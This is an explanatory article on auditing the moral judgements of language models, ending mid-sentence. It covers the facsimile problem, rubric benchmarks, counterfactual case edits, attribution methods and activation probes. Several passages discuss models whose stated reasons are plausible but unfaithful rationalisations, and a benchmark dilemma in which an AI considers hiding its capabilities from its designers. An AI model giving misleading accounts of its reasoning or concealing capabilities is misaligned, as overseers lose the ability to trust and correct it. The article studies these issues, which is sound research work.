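# Tracing Ethical Reasoning in Large Language Models: Probes, Causal Tests and Modular Designs

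## What an audit of a moral judgement has to show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask such models for everyday moral guidance, and organisations use them for content moderation and clinical decision support, where an answer can amount to a moral judgement about a particular person. Research on ethical reasoning in language models tries to establish how such a judgement came about. Its practical use is in audits, in which someone examines a model to learn which considerations produced its verdict (its final moral judgement or choice). The model may also write out reasons before the verdict (a chain of thought) or after it (a post-hoc explanation), but an auditor cannot take either kind of stated reasoning at face value.

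Suppose a patient tells a clinic's assistant, which is built on a language model, that he plans to harm himself, and asks it to tell nobody. The assistant can keep his confidence or alert a member of staff, and it alerts the staff. Many people would agree with that decision, but at least four different processes could have led to it.

The model may have weighed consequences, comparing the risk of injury or death with the loss of the patient's trust. It may have applied a duty to report any danger to life, which overrides the duty to keep a secret. It may have responded only to a surface cue. If the phrase "harm myself" pushes the model toward an alert in any context, it will also alert staff about a patient who writes that he no longer wants to harm himself. Or the model may have continued the conversation as similar texts in its training data continue, since textbooks and professional codes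 often include the rule that confidentiality yields to a serious risk to life. These processes can mix, and the line between imitating moral reasoning and doing it is hard to draw, but they can still produce different verdicts in other cases. If an alert would predictably make the harm more likely, for example because the patient has fled from care before, a verdict based on consequences should change, while one based on a strict duty to report should stay the same.

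Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, use a similar case, in which a doctor considers breaking confidentiality to prevent harm. They imagine two models that both conclude the doctor may disclose. One weighs consequences in all its written steps. The other starts with a duty-based prohibition, moves to questions of character and finishes with costs and benefits. A score based only on verdicts would rate the two models equally.

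### Why agreement with people is not enough

The usual test of a model's moral judgement compares its answers with human ones. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between human and GPT-3.5 ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of those scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. They collected ratings from 374 people in the United States and from four models. The correlations between people and models fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original wordings to 0.46–0.64 on the new ones.

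In one scenario, a person cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him"; in the new version, it was "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to +4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's moved only from −3.9 to −3.82. All four models are old, and the two derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 shifted more than the two from OpenAI, so the figures are weak evidence about a current assistant. They still show that a model can match human ratings almost perfectly on familiar wordings even when its ratings hardly depend on what the person in the scenario did.

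In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which requires that those outputs rest on morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service. He and his colleagues want to test models on questions they have not seen before that mix morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, deceiving a spouse is more acceptable when it serves a surprise party, but whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday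 makes no difference.

Models can also agree with people on the verdict but differ on the reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people's judgements of whistleblowers with those of five models. The models broadly reproduced the pattern of human judgements, but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to disclosure than people did. An assistant with that leaning might alert the clinic's staff as readily as a nurse would, while taking a more favourable view of disclosure.

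### How a transformer turns text into an answer

To examine more than the answers, an auditor needs to know roughly how a model turns the patient's message into a reply. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights until the network predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. They then use human ratings to adjust the weights further so that the replies suit users.

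The program first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. At the last word of "tell nobody", a head may fetch what the model has computed at the word "harm". The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, a vector *x* changes in one layer as follows:

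*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x* and the vectors of earlier tokens)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Schröder and colleagues compare this to rolling an enormous die on which more likely words take up more sides.

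If the auditor asks the model for a one-word verdict, "alert" or "keep", everything that decides between the two words must have reached the residual stream at the token just before the answer. When the model writes out its reasons first, those tokens become part of the input from which it computes the verdict. A chain of thought can therefore influence the verdict while omitting or misdescribing other influences on it.

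The units of the MLP block are neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its own list of weights, adds up the products and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Most neurons do not stand for a single concept, such as confidentiality or danger, because a network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting concepts share them, an arrangement called superposition. This works tolerably as long as few of the concepts occur in the same text, but it means that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron for both competitive sports and strategic competition, which may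 become active on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, whatever its moral content. They also cite earlier work that decomposed a single layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each with one recognisable meaning.

### Ethical theories, moral foundations and three test sets

An auditor needs terms for the considerations that may have produced a verdict, and researchers have mostly borrowed these terms from philosophy and psychology. An ethical theory is a general account of what makes an action right. Huang and colleagues sort models' written reasoning by five such theories, and the clinic case looks different under each.

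- **Deontology**, in Immanuel Kant's version, judges an act by duties that hold independently of results, and forbids treating a person merely as a means. The assistant's duty to keep a confidence meets its duty to protect the patient, and the question is which binds more strictly.
- **Utilitarianism** picks the act with the greatest net balance of good over bad for everyone affected, each person's welfare counting equally. The sum includes future patients who may stay silent once they learn that the clinic's assistant reports what it hears.
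- **Virtue ethics** looks to what a person of good character and practical wisdom would do, here perhaps someone both discreet and compassionate.
- **Contractualism**, which T. M. Scanlon developed, calls an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It gives most weight to the strongest complaint that any one person could raise.
- **Contractarianism**, in David Gauthier's version, derives morality from rules that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. A patient might accept a rule of disclosure in emergencies because he could need it himself.

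Moral Foundations Theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, describes how people make moral judgements rather than which judgements are right. In this theory, a few kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) produce quick intuitions, which people then justify through slower reasoning. In the patient's message, care conflicts with loyalty. Finding information about care in a model's activations does not show which ethical theory, if any, the model's verdicts follow, because a utilitarian and a Kantian both have reasons to prevent the harm.

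Much of the material for experiments comes from three collections of examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which has the most labelled scenarios of the three. Its more than 130,000 examples are divided into five parts covering justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The writers and raters were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases and removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed, so they would have removed any version of the clinic case that divided the raters.

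*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras et al., 2020) contains 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each gives a norm, a situation and an intention, then a moral action with its consequence and an immoral action with its consequence. An experimenter can therefore hold the situation fixed and vary the action. The paper's tests also show that a classifier can score well for the wrong reason. Given an action, its context and its consequence, a classifier distinguished moral from immoral actions with 99% accuracy, largely because the story writers had given moral actions happy endings and immoral ones unhappy endings, so the tone of the consequence was enough to classify the action.

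*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about 104,000 everyday situations and labelled for attributes including moral foundations, legality and cultural pressure. It suits the clinic case better because one situation can have several conflicting rules. For example, "it is wrong to betray a confidence" and "you should get help for someone in danger" could both apply. The rules reflect English-speaking North American norms. The labels in all three collections record people's judgements about a text, not how a model arrives at the same label.

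### Four targets for an audit

Dasdan and colleagues, who observed the neurons of one Llama model on moral prompts, separate four things an audit can measure: prevalence, ranking, behaviour and causal contribution. Prevalence is the share of recorded activity that concerns ethics, according to descriptions of what each neuron responds to. In the clinic case, the auditor would count how many of the neurons active on the patient's message have descriptions that mention harm, duty or trust. Ranking is how high those neurons place when the auditor sorts the active neurons by strength of activation. They might be near the top, or far below neurons for hospitals and late-night chat.

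Neither number is enough to establish how much ethics mattered. A neuron that responds to medical emergencies may carry the fact that justifies an alert, even though its description contains no ethical word. A neuron for "moral dilemmas" could be strongly active without affecting the reply.

One reply is a poor sample of an assistant's behaviour, so the auditor has to run the same message repeatedly and then vary it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum and four models from 2024 and 2025. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is largely within the range produced by repetition alone. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view altered 24.3%. Similarly, an auditor in the clinic would check whether the assistant still alerts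 the staff when a nurse reports the patient's words in the third person.

A piece of internal activity makes a causal contribution if it affects the verdict. To measure this, the auditor must intervene, for instance by removing the activity that represents danger and checking whether the assistant now keeps the secret. Even a clear effect can have several explanations. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, calls for a judgement of conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that shifts the answer could be responding to any of these. To find out which, the auditor needs further prompts that vary one property and hold the others fixed.

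### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the assistant adds to its alert, "I am telling the nurse on duty because your life matters more than secrecy." This explanation is plausible because a reader will find it convincing, but it is faithful only if the reason it gives is what produced the alert. If the phrase "harm myself" would have triggered the same alert in any message, the explanation is plausible but false. A faithful explanation would be "your message contained a phrase that I always report". Nobody at the clinic would be satisfied with that, but the auditor could use it to identify exactly what to fix.

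Human approval of a model's moral reasoning measures how plausible the text is, but leaves open how the model reached its verdict. Schröder and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist. Huang and colleagues note earlier findings that a chain of thought is often a rationalisation after the fact, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise the same possibility for the explanations that accompany moral verdicts. The word "faithfulness" can mislead here, because Huang and colleagues also use it for a score of whether a written argument justifies its moves from one ethical theory to another. An argument could score perfectly on that measure and still have little to do with the computation behind the verdict.

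Researchers have approached the problem in four ways. Some change the patient's message or ask the model for its reasons, and build black-box explanations from its inputs and outputs alone. Others read the model's activations, looking for concepts such as care or confidentiality. A third group alters those activations during the run to see whether the assistant still alerts the staff. A fourth group uses a separate component, called an ethics module, instead of the language model to decide which actions are morally permitted.

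## Auditing from outside: stated reasons and controlled changes to the case

The clinic probably pays for access to the model behind its assistant, and the developer keeps the weights secret. If so, an auditor can send messages and read replies but cannot record activations, so they can only audit from outside. Outside auditing would have advantages even if the developer gave access to the model's internals.

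Testing from outside has the advantage of covering the whole assistant, not just its model. The clinic may have added written instructions, access to patients' records, a filter that scans messages for signs of danger, and the software that sends the alert. If the filter triggers the alert, an auditor who studies only the model's activations will look for the cause in the wrong place. Sending test messages to the working assistant checks all these parts together, and the auditor can send them again after every update.

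The results are also in ordinary language, so a nurse can understand and dispute a finding such as "it alerts us nine times in ten if the patient names a method and four times in ten if he does not". Researchers can put the same cases to people and compare the answers. Black-box tests are also relevant to what Haas and colleagues call moral competence. If no change in the patient's danger ever alters the verdict, the verdict does not depend on the danger, whatever an auditor finds inside the model.

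### Scoring the reasons a model writes

Stated reasoning is the easiest evidence to collect, but an auditor needs a standard for judging it. *MoReBench* (2025) provides one for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, each naming one thing that the reasoning should do or avoid. They weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental) and assigned it to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, explaining how the considerations weigh against each other, giving useful guidance, and avoiding illegal or harmful advice. A second expert then corrected each list.

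In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back because a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would end research that might help patients who lack oxygen. The list gives +3 for pointing out that loss and +3 for a clear conclusion either way, but −3 for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with a colleague.

To grade a response, another language model reads it alongside one criterion at a time and answers yes or no. The score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria, ignoring plus and minus signs, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. (The formula printed in the paper would raise the score of a response that did the harmful thing, but the accompanying description rules that out.)

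A list for the clinic case might give +3 for naming the conflict between secrecy and safety, +2 for considering that an alert could stop the patient from speaking openly again, +2 for proposing a concrete next step and −3 for promising unconditional secrecy. Suppose the assistant does the first two in its reasoning but proposes no next step and makes no such promise. Its reasoning scores (3 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 0.8, with the last 3 points earned by avoiding the promise.

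The automatic judge does not seem to be this method's weak point. *MoReBench* compared the judge's yes-or-no answers with an expert's on 7,176 response-criterion pairs. On F1, a measure of agreement that penalises both missed and false matches, the judge scored at least 76% for every model and type of dilemma tested. A second human expert's lowest score was 73%.

The team then scored the chains of thought of 14 models from 2025. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on harmful advice but only 47.9% of those on weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, which do not match its table of results.) Individual criteria can be more useful to an auditor than these averages, because they can identify specific failures that a developer could act on. In one dilemma, an AI system considers whether to hide from its designers how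 capable its new mental health counsellors are. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote at length about its relationship with the designers but missed a criterion with a weight of +3, because it never considered its obligations to the patients who would rely on the counsellors.

The total score is harder to interpret because longer texts have more chances to meet a criterion. GPT-5-mini scored 64.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.9, but GPT-5-mini's recorded reasoning was about three and a half times as long. After a correction for length, GPT-5-mini scored 14.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40.0. For closed models, the recorded reasoning is usually a summary generated by the developer's system, not the chain of thought itself. If the patient's trust is missing from the summary of the clinic assistant's reasoning, the model may have overlooked it, used it without writing it down, or written about it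 in a passage left out of the summary.

*MoReBench* also checks that its criteria do not favour one verdict. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. This is desirable in a test of reasoning quality, but because arguments for either verdict can score well, a good score cannot establish that the argument led to the verdict. The same problem arises with ethical theories. The researchers told each model which theory to follow on 150 further cases. The models satisfied 65.9% of the criteria for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for utilitarianism, 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism. A model that can argue competently from several theories on request could attach any of those arguments to a verdict it would have given anyway.

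### Sorting the reasons by ethical theory

A quality score does not measure which kind of reason a model gives. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about whom to save when not everyone can survive. In each, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups vary in size and in their members' age, gender, fitness and social status.

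After reading about 100 responses, the researchers drew up a list of 16 rationales. They classed eight as consequentialist, meaning that they judge an act by its results (utilitarianism is the best-known theory of this type). Examples are saving the most lives and saving those who will contribute most in future. They classed the other eight as deontological, including treating everyone equally, following the law and protecting the vulnerable. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each response with the rationales it contained. The main measure is a simple difference:

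gap = share of consequentialist rationales − share of deontological rationales

A gap of +1 means that every rationale is consequentialist, and −1 means that every rationale is deontological. For each dilemma, the researchers asked the models to reason before deciding in one version and to decide before explaining in the other.

Samway and colleagues found that the reasons models gave before a decision, in chains of thought, were clearly more deontological than those they gave afterwards, in post-hoc explanations. They summarise this as chains of thought favouring deontological reasons and post-hoc explanations favouring consequentialist ones, but on average the chains of thought were close to evenly split. The mean gap between consequentialist and deontological rationales was +0.052 in chains of thought and +0.230 in post-hoc explanations, or about 53% and 62% consequentialist. Deontological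 rationales had a clear majority in chains of thought only for some kinds of dilemma, such as those that contrasted men with women (−0.143). In dilemmas about age, even the chains of thought were mostly consequentialist (+0.364).

The order of the task changed the models' decisions as well as their stated reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the models favoured the larger group, they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Some of the post-hoc explanations were therefore for different choices, so the difference in reasons does not by itself show that models decide on one kind of ground and justify themselves on another. Across models, the rationales in chains of thought correlated more strongly with the choices than those in post-hoc explanations. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that chains of thought are the better guide, but acknowledge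 that a correlation cannot establish what caused the choice.

The labels add some uncertainty. Gemini's labels agreed well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.82), but the researchers checked this only for two models and for reasoning written before the decision. The categories are also open to dispute. If the clinic's assistant writes "this patient is vulnerable and I must protect him", that would count as deontological, although a utilitarian could write the same sentence. An auditor at the clinic would also have to draw up a new list of categories, because this one was made for dilemmas about a car whose brakes fail and has no entry for keeping a promise or a confidence.

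### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor can also set the stated reasons aside and vary the case. If the assistant alerts the staff about the original message, three of the processes that might have produced that verdict predict different responses to small changes:

| Change to the patient's message | Weighing consequences | Strict duty to report danger | Reaction to the phrase "harm myself" |
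|---|---|---|---|
| He describes the same plan in other words | alert | alert | keep |
| He writes that he no longer wants to harm himself | keep | keep | alert |
| He explains that an alert would probably make the harm more likely | keep | alert | alert |

No two columns are the same, so clean results on all three changes would distinguish these processes. Replies to the same message vary, so real results are rarely clean, and the auditor has to compare how often the assistant alerts the staff over many runs of each version. A fourth process, continuing the conversation as similar texts in the training data do, has no column because its predictions depend on what those texts contain.

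Sauter and Schirmer (2026) applied this method to 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They used GPT-4o to write up to three new versions of each dilemma with the same possible actions, and reviewed the results by hand. One version spells out the good that breaking the rule would do. Another vividly describes the suffering it would relieve. The last replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

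Each model answered each version 60 times: ten times for every combination of three question formats and two orders of the answers. Averaging over the formats and orders keeps a preference for, say, whichever answer comes first from passing as a moral preference. The effect of a change is then

effect = P(break the rule | changed version) − P(break the rule | original version)

where P is the probability that the model chooses to break the rule. If the clinic's assistant breaks the patient's confidence in 70% of runs on the original message and in 82% once the message describes his distress in detail, the effect is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

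Most of the effects were shifts of 5 to 15 points towards breaking the rule. Nearly every model shifted in that direction, and the size of the shift hardly depended on how often the model broke the rule in the original versions. A harrowing message may therefore shift an assistant that almost always keeps confidences in a plain test case as much as one that often breaks them, and testing only the plain case would not reveal this.

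Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Participants responded most to close relationships (12.2 points) and least to explicit benefits (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original versions did not reliably predict whether it changed its verdicts in the same cases as they did. The comparisons for individual models are rough because they rest on only 20 dilemmas.

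The study also lacks control versions with morally irrelevant changes, such as an equally long description of the waiting room, and this gap matters more for an audit. The effects are unlikely to be noise, because random variation would not push nearly every model in the same direction. But every added detail favoured breaking the rule, so the models might have shifted towards that action just because the new text made it more prominent. An audit of the clinic's assistant should therefore include irrelevant additions and some that count against an alert. It should also combine changes, which Sauter and Schirmer did not do. The effect of a patient's distress, for example, might be large when he is alone but almost disappear when he writes that his sister is with him.

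### Following a judgement through to a decision

A verdict often depends on several smaller judgements, and an auditor can ask about each one. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) did this in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, using cases that earlier researchers had given to people. In each case, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B has, for example, drunk heavily. The researchers tested 12 models, seven both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They asked whether B is responsible for the behaviour, for the disease and for going without the kidney. In a second set of cases, they also asked whether the kidney should go to A, to B or to either at random.

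The models and the people rated responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, at 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale, though averages so close to the top of the scale leave little room for disagreement. But people gave the kidney to A in 67.6% of cases, while models with extended reasoning did so in 9.4% and the other models in 24.7%. Most configurations chose at random almost every time. However, Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini chose B in about a fifth of its answers, compared with 3.2% of people's.

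Hosseini and colleagues then checked whether the format of the questions explained the difference. The models still preferred a random choice when the researchers reworded that option as a coin flip, and when they asked about the kidney without first asking about responsibility. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Most of the models that held B highly responsible but chose the random option acknowledged his responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for fairness. These stated reasons are consistent with the models' ratings but cannot by themselves establish why the models chose as they did.

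The second set of cases also varied what B had known. People's ratings hardly changed with B's knowledge. The models' ratings of responsibility and fault fell sharply when B could not have known that his behaviour endangered his kidneys, and their decisions changed too. Models without extended reasoning gave A the kidney in 37.4% of cases when B had known the risk and in 12.6% when he had no access to the information. B's knowledge therefore affected these models' decisions, even though they usually chose at random. An auditor who saw only the overall preference for chance might have concluded that the models ignored B's conduct.

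A model that answers differently from people is not making an error here, since, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, there is no consensus that past behaviour should count when patients compete for an organ. The researchers also told each model to answer as a participant in a study, so its answers may differ from the advice it would give a hospital. The lesson for the clinic is to ask about each step. An assistant might agree with the nurses that the patient is in danger and that danger can justify breaking a confidence, and still not alert anyone. If the clinic tested only those judgements, it would wrongly conclude that the assistant can be relied on to act.

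### Dividing a verdict among the words of a message

Controlled changes require someone to guess which facts matter. Feature attribution instead scores every word or phrase in the message by its contribution to the output. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LIME and SHAP as the two most widely used methods that work with any model. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Both need only a numerical output from the model for each input, which in the clinic could be the probability that the assistant answers "disclose" rather than "keep".

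LIME approximates the model with a much simpler one that need only be accurate for texts close to the patient's message. The program makes many copies of the message with different words missing and asks the model for its probability of "disclose" on each. It then looks for a formula that predicts these probabilities by adding up one fixed score for every word present. The best formula *g* is the one that minimises

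*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

The sum runs over all the copies *z*. For each copy, *f*(*z*) is the model's probability and *g*(*z*) is the formula's prediction, so *L* measures how badly the formula fits. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original message. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, which leaves most words with a score of zero so that a reader can take in the rest.

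SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Imagine adding the phrases to the message one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of a phrase is the average change in the output at the moment when that phrase arrives. For phrase *i* in a message of *n* phrases, it is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

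The sum runs over every set *S* of the other phrases. |*S*| is the number of phrases in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those phrases are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the phrases in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when phrase *i* is added to *S*.

Suppose the patient's message contains two phrases of interest, a threat ("I am going to harm myself") and a request for secrecy ("please tell nobody"). With invented numbers, the assistant might respond as follows:

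| Phrases present | Probability of "disclose" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Request only | 0.1 |
| Threat only | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.6 |

There are two possible orders, so each counts for half. If the request comes first, it changes the probability from 0.2 to 0.1. If it comes after the threat, it changes it from 0.8 to 0.6. The threat raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 if it comes first and from 0.1 to 0.6 if it comes second. The Shapley values are therefore

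φ(request) = ½ × (0.1 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.15

φ(threat) = ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.55

They add up to the whole difference between the message with neither phrase and the message with both: 0.2 − 0.15 + 0.55 = 0.6. Shapley values always add up this way, but LIME's scores may not.

If LIME weights all four versions equally and applies no penalty, it produces the same two scores, −0.15 and 0.55. The model's output for the full message is 0.6, but LIME's formula predicts 0.625 because no sum of fixed scores can fit all four outputs. If LIME instead halves a version's weight for each missing phrase, the scores become −0.17 and 0.53. The model is the same in both calculations, so the scores differ only because the auditor chose a different definition of closeness.

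The Shapley calculation can also require too many versions of the case to run in full. Two phrases require four versions, but twenty require more than a million, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a sample of versions.

### Where word scores break down

The calculation assumes that "the message without the threat" is a well-defined text, but it rarely is. Removing "not" from "I do not want to harm myself" reverses its meaning, and removing "harm" leaves a sentence that no patient would write. The model may react to how odd the text is, and that reaction then counts towards the missing word's score. An auditor can replace phrases instead of deleting them, for example by changing "please tell nobody" to "please reply soon". This keeps the text natural, but each score now measures the phrase's effect relative to its replacement, so a different replacement could give a different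 score.

The effect of a phrase can also depend on which other phrases are present. In the example, the request for secrecy lowers the probability of disclosure by 0.1 on its own and by 0.2 next to the threat, and its score of −0.15 is the average of the two. Averages like this can make two different models look identical. Suppose a patient writes "I have the pills" and "I will take them all tonight". One model discloses with probability 0.1 unless both sentences are present, and then with probability 0.9. Another starts at the same 0.1 and adds 0.4 for each sentence. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both models, but in the first model either sentence alone leaves the probability of disclosure at 0.1. The auditor can see this difference in the table of probabilities.

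Both methods also need a single number to explain, but a real assistant writes paragraphs. The probability of one exact reply is a poor measure of the decision because it is tiny and depends heavily on wording. The auditor could require a one-word verdict, but that changes the task and may change the verdict. Alternatively, the auditor could let the assistant write freely, label each reply as disclosing or not, and count the replies that disclose. With only fifty replies to each version, the example's ten-point difference between the version with neither phrase and the version with only the request would have a typical error of about seven points, so the auditor could easily miss it. When a closed model's word probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling is the only way to obtain the number.

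Even when scores describe a model accurately, people can mistake them for facts about the world. Ragodos and colleagues found 150 papers in business research that used LIME or SHAP, and 42% of them made this mistake. One claimed that its scores showed what makes hotel guests satisfied. Ragodos and colleagues then tested both methods on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every variable. The scores often didn't match those effects and sometimes had the wrong sign. These experiments used tables of numbers, so they don't measure how well either method works on text. But an auditor could make the same mistake with the clinic's assistant. A score of 0.55 for the threat describes how one model reacts to one message. It is not evidence that the threat justifies disclosure, or that it would have the same effect in another patient's message.

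Different reasons can also produce the same score. A model could give the threat 0.55 because it weighs the risk of death, applies a duty to report, or reacts to the phrase "harm myself". To tell these processes apart, the auditor has to go back to rewriting the case, and can rule out a process only if it would have produced a different verdict from the model's on one of the versions tested.

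## Reading moral concepts in a model's internal activity

Suppose the clinic's assistant alerts the staff and writes that the patient's life is at risk. Its activations might also represent the clinic's risk of a lawsuit if he dies, even though its reply never mentions liability. Rewriting the message would reveal this only if the auditor thought to vary the clinic's liability and the verdict then changed. An auditor who can read the activations could look for liability while the model processes the original message.

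The best reason to look inside a model is that it may represent a consideration it never mentions. Dasdan and colleagues give another reason, which is that cautious replies can have different causes. On prompts about abortion and biased AI, they found active neurons whose descriptions referred to content moderation and harm prevention. A model might hedge because training has made it cautious about sensitive topics or because it has weighed the case, and the two replies could read alike. Such neurons do not show which happened, but they give an auditor something to test.

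### Training a probe and finding a direction

A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for danger, the auditor collects messages in which someone is in danger and similar messages in which nobody is. They run each message through the model and save the residual stream at one layer. This gives one vector per token, so the auditor either keeps the last token's vector or averages over all the tokens. The probe multiplies each number in the resulting vector *x* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability of danger:

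*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to reduce the average of

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for messages with danger and 0 for the others. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to *y*, and it is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The auditor then measures the probe's accuracy on messages that played no part in the training.

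The weights form a vector *w* with the same number of entries as *x*, so they define a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along *w* raises the predicted probability of danger, while moving it at right angles to *w* leaves the probability unchanged. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

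A difference of means is a simpler way to find a direction and requires no training:

*v* = (mean of *x* over messages with danger) − (mean of *x* over messages without danger)

The two methods can disagree. In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers. Danger adds 2 to the first, but both numbers also rise with the length of the message.

| Message | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
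| Short, danger | 3 | 1 |
| Long, danger | 5 | 3 |
| Short, no danger | 1 | 1 |
| Long, no danger | 3 | 3 |

The means are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference is (2, 0), which is what danger adds. This direction detects danger poorly because the long harmless message scores as high as the short dangerous one. A well-trained probe would approach the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and so cancels out length. It separates dangerous from harmless messages perfectly, even though danger has no effect on the second number. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. The weights a probe uses to read a concept can therefore differ from what the concept adds to the activations.

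The meaning of a direction also depends on the comparison texts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed differences of means for five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They compared scenarios about care, for example, either with scenarios about the other foundations or with breaches of ordinary social convention. The first comparison isolates what is specific to care, while the second also includes what different kinds of moral wrong have in common.

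Yu and colleagues then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation and measured how far each post's activation pointed along each direction. They report that the models distinguish the foundations in a way that matches human judgements. According to their analysis, this structure emerges while a model learns to predict text, and the later training that turns the model into an assistant changes only parts of the structure.

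### Splitting an activation into features

An auditor who never thinks of liability will not train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because it needs no list of concepts. It is a separate network that learns from the activations on a very large number of texts to rewrite each activation as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *f*₁(*x*) *d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*) *d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*) *d*ₙ + *c*

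Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of feature *i* in this activation, and *c* is a constant vector. An SAE usually has many more features than *x* has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one text. In the simplest design, the SAE computes each strength as a neuron would, from its own list of weights *e*ᵢ and a constant *a*ᵢ:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *a*ᵢ)

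Training adjusts all these vectors and constants to minimise

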